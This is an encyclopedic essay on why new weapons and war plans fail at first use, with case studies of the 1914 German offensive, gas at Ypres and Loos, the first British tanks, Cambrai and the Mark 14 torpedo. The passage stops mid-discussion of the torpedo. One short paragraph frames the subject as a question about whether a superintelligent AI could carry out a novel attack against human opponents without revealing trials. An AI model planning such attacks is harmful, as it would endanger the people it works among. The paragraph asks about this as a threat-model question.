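# Debut failures of novel weapons and untested war plans

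## Why first use goes wrong and why trials give secrets away

A new weapon, or a war plan that nobody has carried out before, often does worse at its first use than its makers expected. The usual remedy is to test it beforehand and fix whatever goes wrong, but in war an opponent who sees the test can prepare for the attack. Planners therefore have to choose between testing in view of the enemy, which may give away the surprise, and keeping the secret, which may mean attacking with something that has only worked in a workshop. The British army faced this choice with its first tanks in 1916, and people who plan cyberattacks face it now.

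A debut failure is a first use in earnest that falls well short of what its planners expected. A trial is any test, rehearsal or small-scale use meant to find out whether a weapon or plan works. Many trials stay private. A revealing trial is one the opponent can observe and learn from.

To try out an attack without revealing it, planners often build a test bed, a private copy of the target or battlefield. Civilian engineers do much the same. *The Problem-Solving Process*, a text on product development, describes trial and error as a cycle of thinking of a solution, building a prototype of it and of the setting where people will use it, running the two together, and studying the errors. A company can visit its customer to get the setting right, but an army usually can't visit the enemy's fortress, so its copy will be wrong somewhere. A difference between copy and target that changes the result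 is called a fidelity gap.

### The price of a test

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) groups new weapons with spies, double agents and cracked codes as secrets that lose value with use. Each can surprise an opponent, but each use risks showing the opponent how the surprise works, so the owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. Axelrod recommends holding the secret back until the stakes pass a certain level, then using it. He illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting costs money. A player who acts on the first roll, whatever it is, can expect to win $7. Waiting for a three or better raises the expected win to $8.25, but waiting for a six leads to an average loss of $3.

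The rule of saving a surprise for the highest stakes counts against a revealing trial, which gives away part of the secret when there is nothing to gain except knowledge. But for a new weapon, the same rule also puts the risk of a debut failure where the stakes are highest. Codebreakers know that their method works because they are reading the messages, while a weapon held in reserve may never have worked at all. Axelrod adds that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes are large.

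How much harm a revealing trial does depends on what the enemy can do about it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long studied the related choice of whether to reveal a secret capability in peacetime. Rivals must know about a capability to be impressed by it, but that knowledge may help them find countermeasures. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is not unique and when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt. The same ought to hold for tests, since a leak does little harm if the defender would need five years to respond and the attack is next month.

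The United States faces this trade-off today. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing (tests by ordinary users in realistic conditions), lists security, safety, cost and logistics among the limits on live tests. Partly for security reasons, DOT&E wants more testing in a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. Simulation protects secrets but leaves more room for differences between the test and real combat. DOT&E says that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them, and that recent programs in shipboard electronic warfare had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies.

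Officials sometimes treat even written test results as a security risk. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Defense Department said would strengthen its "operational security posture". POGO, a watchdog group that republished the reports, argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. It also found that the files were still on the same website in mid-August.

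### Five places where a first use can fail

A new weapon can simply break. American troops received the M16 rifle without adequate testing, as the Project On Government Oversight notes, and it failed in combat. Trials are good at catching such failures. In fiscal 2025, the US Navy tested its new long-range missile for attacking radars three times against simulated air defenses at a California range, and only one test succeeded, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. Even so, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, does not expect the missile's main operational test until after it has entered service.

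A working device can still fail because its crews or tactics are not ready. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018), the American military historian Trevor Dupuy held that weapons and tactics often did not match and that armies seldom got everything they could out of a new weapon.

The target may also differ from what the planners assumed. The concrete may be thicker than the photographs suggested, or the computers may run a version of the software that nobody on the attacking side has seen. A device built exactly to specification can then fail because the specification relied on wrong assumptions about the target.

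The enemy can also react by moving, jamming, putting out decoys, or doing something odd that happens to work. It can do so within minutes of the attack, or months before it if a trial gave the secret away.

Finally, the attack can succeed when nobody is ready to exploit it. Exploitation means turning a first success into a lasting gain before the opponent recovers, and it needs reserves, supplies and orders arranged beforehand. Commanders who half expect a new weapon to fail have little reason to arrange them. This may be the most damaging way to fail, since the secret is gone and the enemy has time to study the weapon.

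### What better reasoning could remove

Some of the best evidence on how many of these failures a cleverer planner could have foreseen comes from circuit-board factories. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) traced the faults that appeared after a computer manufacturer installed two new kinds of machine. One used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste on a circuit board, and the other used a robot arm with a camera to place components on the dots. Users ran into 27 faults serious enough to fix, and 22 of them had surprised both builders and users.

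In 10 of the 22 cases, the designers already had enough information to prevent the fault but had not seen its implications. In another 5, the relevant information existed in the factory but had never reached the designers. The last 7 arose because people changed something or wanted something new after the machine was installed.

One of the 10 involved slipping parts. The designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their laboratory to save the money needed to comply with rules on hazardous materials. On the factory floor, the little mounds of paste were firm enough to push a component sideways if its legs landed on the slope of a mound. The designers already had the facts they needed to foresee this, but they had not thought hard enough about what the fidelity gap in their test bed might hide.

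The robot's camera had to pick out metal patterns against the background of the board. It did so reliably on the samples the factory had sent, which were all green, but it sometimes failed on the light yellow boards that were also in the factory. Nobody could have deduced from the green samples that yellow boards existed. A good engineer might have thought to ask, and the factory staff would have answered, but an enemy would not willingly give away that kind of information.

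The laser inspector's trouble began some months after installation, when engineers working on something else made the film that coats the boards slightly thinner. The laser started to pass through the film and bounce off metal layers underneath. Nobody could have discovered this problem at the design stage, because the engineers had not yet decided to change the film. Von Hippel and Tyre compare this case with that of the designers of the first supersonic aircraft, who lacked many facts but could rely on the laws of physics staying the same while they looked for them. People can change the conditions a design depends on, as the factory engineers did by accident and a defender would try to do deliberately.

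Von Hippel and Tyre knew which fact mattered in each case because engineers had already diagnosed the fault, so these figures don't show that thought alone could have prevented 10 of the 22 failures. Beforehand, a board's color was one attribute among many, such as weight, flexibility and electrical properties, and it mattered only because the designers had happened to choose a camera. They suggest that checking every such interaction in advance might be unfeasible. It would be less so for a planner who could think much faster. Two machines at one company are also a small sample, and the proportions in war could be quite different. The early timing of the problems does carry over to war. Most of the mismatches between machine and factory that existed from the start came to light within a month of installation. A factory can tolerate that, but a surprise attack may be over in an hour, before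 anyone can fix such problems.

Applied to weapons, the factory cases suggest that better reasoning can help most with failures of exploitation, since having the reserves in the right place is largely a matter of planning for success. Reasoning can also prevent many device failures where the physics is well known, and private tests can catch others. It can produce better tactics, but finding out whether tired people can carry them out takes at least a rehearsal. Planners need facts about the target, and reasoning can help them decide which facts to look for and design an attack with enough margin to work if the target differs from what they expected. Reasoning helps least with the enemy's reaction, because the enemy may not have decided yet what to do.

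### Friction

Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought in the Napoleonic Wars, gave the classic account of why plans go wrong. In *On War*, he called the cause friction, and thought it was the one idea that broadly separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. His example is a traveler who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before night, four or five leagues on a good road with fresh horses. The traveler then meets only ordinary problems: the next station has no horses, or only bad ones, the country turns hilly, the roads are poor, and it gets dark. In the end the traveler is glad to reach a miserable lodging.

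Friction multiplies in an army, Clausewitz argues, because even a battalion that looks like a single unit consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. An engineer can deal with friction in a machine because it occurs at only a few points. Friction in an army occurs everywhere and is compounded by chance, as when fog hides the enemy or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

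Small risks add up when a plan has many parts. If twenty separate things must go right, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the whole plan has only about a 36 percent chance of going as written.

Clausewitz claims that knowledge of friction "can never be learnt theoretically", which matters to anyone hoping to plan a perfect first attack. He compares the theorist to a swimming master who teaches the strokes on dry land. In the next chapter, he says that only habituation to war can reduce an army's friction. He calls peacetime exercises a weak substitute but still values them, because a soldier who has met a thing even once is already half acquainted with it. He also advises states at peace to hire foreign officers who have seen war. So an army can borrow some experience, and Clausewitz's position is less absolute than the quotation suggests.

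A planner can allow for a mishap without predicting it. The traveler could not have known that the horses would be gone, but could have set out at noon. Clausewitz wants a general to know about friction partly so that he does not expect a precision that war does not permit. In a surprise attack, though, adding spare time also increases the chance that somebody will notice.

*Weapons for Strategic Effect* (Gray 2001) argues that better information would not get rid of friction. In the 1990s the American admiral William Owens had predicted that computers would soon give US forces a nearly perfect live picture of a battlefield 200 miles square. Gray thought this was nonsense, and that commanders would find ways to lose even with such a picture. In May 1940, for example, Hitler halted his tanks for two days as they were about to stop the British army from forming a defensible perimeter around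 Dunkirk, and most of that army escaped by sea. Gray attributes the order mainly to a wish to save the tanks for the coming battle for France and to confidence that the air force would finish the job, and only in small part to bad information.

This is a good argument against faith in sensors, but a weaker one against a planner with better judgment, because it relies on bad judgment that such a planner would lack. Gray's other point, that war is a contest with an enemy who has an independent will, holds against both. He also concedes that friction hampers every side, so the better force wins most of the time, much as the better football teams win most of their games. But a planner who can use a surprise only once has no later attempts to make up for a failure.

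### What counts as a failure

Engineers commonly define failure as the end of an item's ability to do its job. This definition fits new weapons badly because a weapon that never worked, unlike a pump that wears out, had no ability to lose.

Suppose planners expect a new bomb to destroy 80 of 100 bunkers and it destroys 30, where the old bombs would have destroyed 10. This is a debut failure measured against the plan, even though it is a threefold improvement on the old method. A third standard is whether the attackers should have kept the bomb secret for longer. If the defenders respond by strengthening the other 70 bunkers, and another two months of work would have produced a bomb that destroyed all 80, the attackers would have done better to wait, even though they beat the old method. Because debut failure is defined against the plan, boastful planners fail more often than modest ones with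 the same weapon. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and such high hopes are easily disappointed.

Success is just as hard to define. *Is military technology deterministic?* (Roland, 2020) discusses the historian Kelly DeVries's proposal to treat effectiveness, invincibility and decisiveness as separate ideas. A weapon can do its job well without being unbeatable or settling a war.

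DeVries (1997), in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, had earlier questioned whether the longbow, famous as a war-winning weapon, deserves the credit for English victories such as Dupplin Moor in 1332, Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415. A fair count must also include the defeats of English armies full of archers, at Patay in 1429 and Formigny in 1450. Raudzens (1990), in *War-Winning Weapons*, had already framed claims that particular weapons won wars as a problem of measurement. Dupuy did not think that technology by itself had decided success or failure on the battlefield, though the Dupuy Institute records that he considered nuclear weapons a possible exception.

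Selection bias affects any collection of debut failures. People remember fiascos and triumphs and forget new weapons that worked about as well as expected. Most weapons that failed badly in private trials never reached combat, so the record of first use makes new ideas look better than they were. Some failures are still secret. These biases don't all distort the record in the same direction, and nobody knows how large they are, so famous cases can show how first uses fail but not how often.

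Much of the current interest in these cases comes from a question about advanced AI. Suppose a planner, perhaps a superintelligent AI, reasons much better than its opponents but has no special access to facts it has not observed. Could it get a novel attack right the first time, without trials that warn the defender?

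## War plans, gas and tanks on the Western Front, 1914 to 1917

### The German plan of 1914

In August 1914 Germany went to war with a plan that its General Staff had refined for years but never carried out. Most of the army was to march through Belgium into northern France, defeat the French in about six weeks, and then turn east against Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, set out the idea in a memorandum he finished as he retired at the end of 1905. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, changed parts of the plan and had to put it into practice.

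The German staff rehearsed what it could. On staff rides, officers traveled through country where they might one day fight and worked out what orders they would give. In war games they did the same over maps, with some of them playing the French. Railway officers kept revising the timetables for carrying the army to the frontier. Nobody had ever tried the move at full scale, but in August 1914 some three million men got there more or less on schedule. It helped that the trains ran on German track with German crews and that no enemy could interfere.

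A new weapon also made a successful debut that month. The Belgian forts around Liège blocked the route, and the first infantry assault on them went badly. Krupp had secretly built howitzers that fired 42-centimeter shells, and once these joined the older siege guns, the remaining forts fell within days. The forts' designers had planned for shells half that width. The gunners had been able to practice on a range at home, and the defenders couldn't move or thicken the forts in a week.

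The march that followed was harder to rehearse. The soldiers on the outer edge of the advance, many of them reservists fresh from civilian life, covered roughly 300 miles in a month of summer heat, fighting on the way. Belgian demolitions kept the railheads far behind them, so horses and lorries had to carry supplies over a distance that grew every day. In his history of military supply, Martin van Creveld estimated that about 60 percent of German lorries had broken down by the time the army reached the river Marne. He didn't think shortages lost the battle there, but he thought they would soon have stopped the advance anyway.

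Moltke was in Luxembourg, more than 100 miles from the armies that mattered most, and depended on overloaded radio links that could deliver a message many hours late. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, used the working railways behind him to move troops from his eastern flank to Paris. In early September a new French army attacked from there into the side of the German advance. The German First Army turned to face the attack, which opened a gap of about 30 miles between the First and Second Armies, and British and French troops moved into it. Moltke sent a lieutenant colonel by car to find out what was happening. On September 9, with that officer's approval, both German armies began to retreat.

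War games had allowed for French counterattacks, including ones using troops moved by rail. But the players could not learn how quickly Joffre would recover from the heavy defeats of August, because a German officer played the French, or how little Moltke would know, because everyone sat in one building. Other weaknesses were known before the war. Schlieffen had warned in his memorandum that the Germans would find themselves too weak for the whole enterprise before they had got far into France, and his plan relied on units that did not exist.

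Historians disagree about whether there was a fixed "Schlieffen Plan". Gerhard Ritter, who published Schlieffen's memorandum in the 1950s, treated it as the basis of what Germany did in 1914. From 1999 Terence Zuber argued that it was mainly a plea for a bigger army, and that German generals invented the famous plan after the war to blame Moltke for spoiling it. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Annika Mombauer, among others, have rejected much of Zuber's case. The answer affects how severe the failure of 1914 appears. If Germany had a fixed plan for victory in six weeks, the plan failed completely, but if Moltke had planned only the opening moves and meant to improvise the rest, the Marne looks more like an ordinary lost battle. On either account, the German columns advanced too fast for their supplies to keep up or for Moltke to control them.

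### Gas

The German army's first large attack with gas shells failed because of the cold. On January 31, 1915, at Bolimów, west of Warsaw, its guns fired about 18,000 shells containing xylyl bromide, a tear gas. The liquid hardly evaporated at that temperature, and the Russians barely noticed it. A chemist could probably have predicted this from the usual temperatures of a Polish winter. The attack gave away little of the Germans' secret, though, because the Russians did not realize what had been fired at them and the western Allies were not alarmed.

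The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. Chlorine boils at about −34°C, so cold was no longer a problem, but the attackers now needed the right wind. German engineers had buried nearly 6,000 cylinders along the front at Ypres in Belgium by mid-April, but then had to wait. Meanwhile, a German deserter told the French about the gas and showed them a protective pad, but Allied commanders mostly discounted his story.

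The wind turned on the afternoon of April 22. Some 150 tons of chlorine drifted over French and Algerian troops, who died or fled, and a gap of about four miles opened in the Allied line. The German commanders had not expected the gas to work so well and had made no plans to exploit its success. Erich von Falkenhayn, who had replaced Moltke, regarded the attack partly as an experiment and partly as a distraction from troop movements to the east, and he had provided no large reserve. The infantry advanced about two miles behind the cloud and dug in for the night. Haber reportedly complained later that the army had wasted the surprise on an experiment.

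The surprise of gas wore off quickly because a crude mask takes only days to make. When the Germans released gas again two days later, Canadian soldiers held on for hours by breathing through wet cloths. Troops had cotton pads within weeks, and by July the British had issued chemically treated hoods to their whole force in France. The National Army Museum's *Attack of the tanks* describes some early success, followed by countermeasures and the Allies' own use of gas.

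The British first released gas at Loos on September 25, 1915. They planned 40 minutes of gas and smoke, hoping to outlast the German masks. The wind was weak and in places blew the wrong way, and the gas injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, though it killed few of them. Elsewhere it helped the infantry capture the town. The reserves were too far back, arrived exhausted, and attacked the next day with very heavy losses. Within five months, the German and British armies had each used gas to open a gap in the enemy line and then failed to get enough men through it in time.

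### The memorandum against "driblets"

The British officers behind the tank meant to make better use of their surprise. Ernest Swinton, an army engineer, had been pressing since October 1914 for an armored vehicle on caterpillar tracks that could flatten barbed wire and destroy machine guns. In February 1916, soon after ministers and generals saw a prototype demonstrated at Hatfield Park, he wrote a paper on how to use it. *Tanks in the Great War* (Fuller, 1920) reprints long extracts from the paper. J. F. C. Fuller was the Tank Corps's chief staff officer from December 1916 to August 1918 and became its best-known advocate.

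Swinton argued that a tank attack would depend almost entirely on novelty, so no later attempt could have the same chance as the first. He therefore wanted the army to hide its tanks until all were ready and launch them with the infantry in one great attack, rather than use them "in driblets" as the factories delivered them. The ground should be free of woods, canals and deep cuttings, and the British artillery should aim mainly at the German guns, since those could destroy a tank. Swinton thought the army might break through the German defenses in a day if all went well, though he admitted this was optimistic. He wanted commanders to have reinforcements, guns and supplies ready to follow.

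Other officers also wanted the tanks concentrated. The Western Front Association's *Notes on Tactics for Tanks* reproduces a June 1916 paper by Lieutenant Colonel J. Brough, who first commanded the tanks in France. Brough wanted all 150 tanks then on order to fight in one zone under their own commander, with tactics as simple as possible because the machine was already complicated enough. In July Captain Giffard Martel, who had just seen the British offensive on the Somme open, added that tanks should attack without the usual preliminary bombardment.

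Army headquarters in France was more cautious, according to *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training* (Ventham, 2016). In its guidance of August 16, headquarters pointed out that a long line of tanks would find it difficult to approach unseen, start by surprise and then keep direction accurately. By then it was also clear that there would be few tanks. Headquarters therefore offered commanders several other methods, including attacks by pairs of tanks on chosen targets.

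### A practice battlefield without craters

The tank crews trained on a mock battlefield a mile and a half wide, on a private estate at Elveden in eastern England. Martel designed it, and three battalions of laborers dug it. It had British trenches, a no-man's-land and three successive German lines, with the obstacles crews could expect to meet. The army had measured captured German trenches to find out how wide a gap tanks had to cross.

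Hill (2020), in *The Development and Use of Armoured Vehicles in the First World War*, found that none of the British test grounds had the craters or deep mud of the front. A tank that could do nearly 4 miles an hour on dry, flat ground usually managed between 0.2 and 1 in battle. At that pace it could run out of fuel within about five miles, and three of the tanks that fought successfully on the first day had to turn back for more fuel.

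The British army could have seen this gap between its preparations and battlefield conditions, because its soldiers were living among the craters. Major Allen Holford-Walker, who commanded one of the two tank companies that fought, asked for at least the officers to spend three weeks at the front to see the ground, but nobody arranged it. The army also refused to let Walter Wilson, one of the tank's two main designers, visit the front, and he first saw it nine days after the tanks' debut.

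The crews had little time to practice, even on easy ground. Tanks for training only began to reach Elveden in June, and many drivers had spent no more than an hour or two in one before leaving for France. One officer, Lieutenant Basil Henriques, later said that his crew had fired from a moving tank only once and had received no lessons in map reading, compass work or signaling. Swinton had meant to practice with infantry next, but ran out of time. There was some joint training in France, but the crews spent much of their time repairing the tanks and demonstrating them to visiting officers, some of whom asked to see them knock down trees. After watching an exercise on August 26, the British commander in chief, Sir Douglas Haig, wrote in his diary that "we require to clear our ideas" about how to handle tanks in battle.

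### How practice wore out the tanks

Training also damaged the tanks. The designers had built the first ones to travel only about 50 miles, because they expected each to cross the enemy's trenches once and then be finished. By the summer of 1915 the army had begun to want a machine that could keep fighting deep inside the German defenses, but Hill shows that the committee in charge never passed this on as a requirement for longer-lasting tracks. Nobody had allowed for training mileage either. Wilson told a Royal Commission in 1919 that "what none of us had our minds on was training". The tanks had no instruments to record their mileage.

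The weak parts were the steel rollers that carried the tank's weight along its tracks. They slowly spread and worked loose under nearly 30 tons. In June headquarters asked for a full demonstration before it would order more tanks, and 25 tanks took part in a mock attack at Elveden on July 21. Mechanics tidied them up afterward but did not replace the rollers. Most or all of those tanks then went to C Company, the first company to leave for France. The move was so secret that Wilson didn't know about it and had no chance to inspect the tanks.

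Hill compared what happened to individual tanks on September 15, the day of the first attack, and found that six, all with early delivery numbers, had track failures on the way to battle or during it. D Company's newer tanks had no track failures, and as far as Hill could establish, neither did the replacement tanks issued to C Company. The comparison is imperfect because no complete record of each tank's age survives, and a broken track can be either the cause or the result of a tank falling into a trench. But it fits Wilson's testimony, and Hugh Elles, who took command of the tanks in France two weeks later, listed the tracks as the most urgent thing to fix. Heavier rollers solved the problem in January 1917.

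So testing a weapon in private can wear it out, even if the weapon stays secret. The army could have found the fault without a battle by adding up how far each tank had already traveled.

### September 15, 1916

General Sir Henry Rawlinson, whose Fourth Army was to make the main attack, first suggested using the tanks without fully revealing them. They would attack by moonlight, help take only the first German line, and withdraw in the dark before the enemy understood what had attacked them. They could repeat this on later nights. Haig doubted that all the tanks would get back before daylight, and he wanted to take three lines at once and send cavalry through the gap. Rawlinson gave way and spread the tanks along the front in twos and threes, mostly against strongpoints.

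The artillery plan made the infantry depend on the tanks. Fourth Army left lanes about 100 yards wide in its bombardment to avoid hitting its own tanks. Tanks repeatedly failed to turn up, and the infantry behind them faced German machine guns that had not been shelled.

Sources agree that the army assigned 49 tanks to the attack, but they give different counts for what happened next. The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* seems to follow Fuller's count, while Ventham uses a different one.

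| Stage | Fuller | Ventham | The Tank Museum | National Army Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Reached the assembly or starting points | 32 | 36 | 32 | not given |
| Set off across the start line | not given separately | 30 | not given | not given |
| Then broke down | 9 | 9 | not given | not given |
| Then got stuck ("ditched") | 5 | 5 | not given | not given |
| Went into action | 18 | 16 | 18 | 15 |

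Fuller divides the 18 into nine that pushed ahead of the infantry and nine that never caught up with it but cleared out Germans still resisting behind the advance. The counts differ mainly because they start at different stages. Ventham counts 36 tanks at the assembly positions and 30 crossing the start line, and Fuller's 32 lies between those stages. Both subtract the same 14 losses, which leaves Fuller with 18 and Ventham with 16. The National Army Museum says 15 moved into no-man's-land, which is close to Ventham's figure. Ventham also cites a count of 21 in action. That equals the 30 starters minus only the nine breakdowns, so it may include tanks that got stuck after they had begun to fight. On any of these counts, fewer than half of the 49 did anything to the Germans, and mechanical trouble and bad ground stopped far more of them than German guns did.

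Results varied greatly along the front. Fuller reports that of the 17 tanks that moved off with XV Corps in the center, 12 reached their starting points and 11 crossed the German trenches. If those 11 are among the 18 he counts in action, only seven of the other 32 went into action. XV Corps had D Company's newer tanks, which supports Hill's argument about wear, although the ground and the defenses also differed.

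Tanks that got through could be very effective. One stopped astride a trench near Flers and fired along it, then drove behind it, and about 300 Germans surrendered. Three others entered Flers with the infantry and found that the defenders had fled. Another got as far as Gueudecourt, a mile or so beyond, and destroyed a field gun before a shell set the tank on fire. Only two of its crew got back. By the end of the day the British had advanced about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front and taken two villages, Flers and Courcelette, but they had not opened a gap for the cavalry.

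The tanks' debut was a failure by the standard of Haig's plan, but closer to a modest success given that Rawlinson had told Haig not to expect too much from them at first.

Haig was still delighted. He told the tank's backers that the army had taken its objectives wherever tanks advanced and had failed wherever they did not. His comparison was good evidence that the attack depended on tanks, but it exaggerates how much they added. When a tank broke down, the infantry often lost its artillery support as well, which left it worse off than if no tank had been assigned to it.

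Ten days later, the value of tanks was clearer when one helped infantry take a heavily wired trench near Gueudecourt that they had earlier failed to capture. The tank drove along the trench, followed by soldiers throwing grenades. In less than an hour they captured nearly 1,500 yards of trench and 370 prisoners, and lost five men. But nine of the 13 tanks in action on September 25 and 26 got stuck in shell holes. In November the army gathered 52 tanks for an attack near Beaumont-Hamel, and mud kept 44 of them out of the fighting.

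### Too soon?

Many people had wanted Haig to wait. Stern, the banker who ran tank production, hoped to keep the tanks secret until there were enough for a mass attack, and Hill lists Churchill among those who agreed. Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development* quotes the journalist Charles Repington as saying that Churchill wanted about a thousand. In his later history of the war, Churchill attacked Haig for revealing the tanks prematurely, according to the International Churchill Society (2016). The French, who were building their own tanks, also protested. In July General Sir William Robertson, the head of the army in London, wrote to Haig on behalf of Lloyd George, the war minister, to ask whether it would be better to wait until there were more tanks.

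Haig replied that he understood the drawbacks but would use even a few tanks if the likely gain outweighed the loss of the secret. On August 22 he wrote that it would be "folly not to use any means at my disposal" in what he expected to be the year's crowning effort. He was under pressure from the French and from critics at home, and the British had suffered 57,000 casualties on the first day of the offensive.

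His headquarters also had three reasons for using tanks early that did not depend on the Somme, according to Scott's 1935 newspaper article *The Tanks*. It wanted to see them work on a modest scale before relying on them in a larger battle, it thought German spies had probably found out about them already, and it expected them to raise the troops' morale. Scott accepts the point about morale but says headquarters overestimated the threat from spies, since rumors of tanks had reached Berlin and nobody there had believed them.

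The wish for a modest trial meant deliberately accepting that the trial would reveal the tank to the enemy. Fuller, though enthusiastic about mass attacks, later defended this choice, arguing that battle was the only true test of a weapon and that the lessons of the Somme justified using tanks there. Ventham also thinks Haig was probably right, since the secret was unlikely to last until spring, and quotes the military writer Basil Liddell Hart as reporting that some senior Tank Corps officers came to the same conclusion. Blackwell's summary of a book by the historian Bryn Hammond calls trial and error inevitable, because nobody knew how the machines would perform in combat.

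Hill also points out, against Swinton's side, that if the army had spaced the tanks evenly, as Swinton wanted, and lost them at the September 15 rate, gaps would soon have outnumbered working tanks by about four to one. More tanks of the same kind would have made the line longer but left the same proportion of gaps. Worn rollers and cratered ground caused common-cause failures, in which a single problem could disable many tanks at once.

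Even so, Fuller's lessons don't quite support the claim that the British needed a battle to learn them. He says that the crews had too little training, that the tanks needed thorough reconnaissance and their own supply system, and that secrecy had left commanders with little idea of how to use them. The British could have learned almost all of this at home, with a shelled field, a few infantry battalions and another two months. Much of the trouble came from keeping the tanks secret from their own side. But they could not have learned at home how German soldiers would react. Some fled and many surrendered, while German gunners stayed and fired.

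Waiting would have meant delaying the tanks' debut from September to the following spring, because the factories did not finish the first 150 until late October, when the mud would have stopped them. Haig asked for far more tanks within days of the attack, and by the end of the month there was an order for 1,000. Without the debut, that order might have come much later. If Haig made a mistake, it was being too eager, which doesn't fit well with the picture of hidebound generals who had to have the tank forced on them. Several historians dispute that picture, including Childs (1996) in *British tanks 1915-18, manufacture & employment*.

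Fuller doubted whether any novel machine in history had proved "so efficient on first use" as the tank, or needed so few changes in the two years that followed. Yet he also wrote that September 15 was "not a great success" for the tanks. He was praising the design and criticizing the day's operations, whose shortcomings he blamed on hasty training and bad ground. The design deserved some of this praise, since the basic shape, the tracks and the ability to cross trenches all worked, and later British heavy tanks kept them. But only 18 of 49 tanks went into action, which was hardly efficient, and Fuller said openly that his book was uncritical. Philip Johnson, by then in charge of tank design at the War Office, told the Royal Commission that the first model had been a failure, but he was a witness for the Treasury, which wanted to pay the inventors as little as possible.

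### Cambrai

The British finally tried something like Swinton's plan at Cambrai on November 20, 1917, with 378 fighting tanks and about 100 more for supplies and other support. They attacked over firm ground that shelling had not broken up. They fired no preliminary bombardment, as Martel had urged 16 months earlier, because their gunners had by then learned to aim from maps and calculations without ranging shots. The infantry had practiced with the tanks, and instructors at the tank school in southern England had copied a section of the German defenses. The German trenches were too wide for a tank to cross unaided, so the tanks carried huge bundles of brushwood to drop into them. By nightfall the British had advanced about four miles in places.

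Cambrai shows that Swinton was partly wrong about surprise. The Germans had known about tanks for 14 months, but a mass attack still caught them unprepared because they did not know where or when it would come. But most of the method was Swinton's. Before any tank had fought, he, Brough and Martel had written down the case for attacking in large numbers, on suitable ground and with little warning. The Somme did more to make senior commanders take tanks seriously, and to get better ones built, than to show how to use them.

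The tanks were still unreliable at Cambrai. On the first day 71 broke down and 43 got stuck, together about 30 percent of the fighting tanks, and German fire knocked out another 65. This was an improvement on Flers, where, by Fuller's count, breakdowns and bad ground had kept more than 60 percent from getting into action. But the army also had enough tanks at Cambrai to lose over a hundred and keep attacking.

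The tanks' mediocre debut in 1916 revealed the weapon to the Germans but also made it look less dangerous than it was. The Germans issued armor-piercing bullets and used field guns against tanks, and at the village of Flesquières their gunners destroyed many on the first day. But, as Ventham notes, the tanks' limited success on the Somme gave Germany little reason to build many of its own, although shortages and politics may have mattered as much.

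The British again failed to exploit the gap they had opened. A bridge that the cavalry needed collapsed under a tank, and only a small party of horsemen got across the canal beyond the German lines. The National Army Museum blames the failure on a lack of infantry reinforcements. The long battle at Ypres that summer and autumn had used up many of the reserves, and others had gone to Italy. Swinton had asked in February 1916 for fresh troops and supplies to stand ready, so the problem was foreseeable without a trial. The Germans brought up reinforcements by rail and counterattacked on November 30, and within a week they had retaken most of the ground.

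## Secret weapons of the Second World War

The British army had worn out its first tanks by practicing in them, but between the world wars the US Navy tested its standard submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, too little. To save money and protect a secret device inside the torpedo, the navy almost never fired one with a live warhead, and it went to war in December 1941 with three serious faults undiscovered. It then tested another secret device, a radio fuze for antiaircraft shells, almost continuously. The first time a ship used the fuze in battle, it shot down an aircraft.

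### The Mark 14 torpedo

In the 1930s a torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to Frederick Milford's history for the Naval Submarine League. The navy allotted $143,000 to develop the Mark 14, so 15 live shots would have used it all up. For practice, crews replaced the warhead with a head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and a boat could collect it. They also set practice shots to pass under the target ship, to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo.

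The U.S. Navy's secret device was the Mark 6 exploder. Battleships had heavy armor along their sides but little underneath, so the navy wanted a torpedo that would pass below a ship, detect its magnetism and explode under the keel. The Japanese navy responded to the same armor with a bigger, faster torpedo that exploded on contact, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*.

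In 1926 the navy fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. Matthews (2011) writes in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* that the navy declared the program a success on the basis of these two live shots. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance never ran another destructive test of the exploder before the war, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history (Rowland and Boyd, 1953). The navy's chief once offered the bureau an old destroyer as a target, but he forbade live warheads and wanted the bureau to pay for refloating the ship if it sank, and the bureau declined.

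The bureau gave the fleet a dummy exploder that lacked the magnetic part, and sailors did not know that the real one existed until the summer of 1941. The bureau had a manual written but kept it in a safe. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders, so the secrecy mainly kept information from the Americans who would have to use the weapon.

During the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships, by Matthews's count.

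### Running too deep

Many of the torpedoes were passing under their targets. A torpedo finds its depth by measuring the pressure of the water outside, which works well when the water is still. But water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure along its tapered tail, where the designers had put the opening for the depth gauge. At speed the gauge showed too shallow a depth, and the controls steered the torpedo down to correct it. Milford notes that the error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

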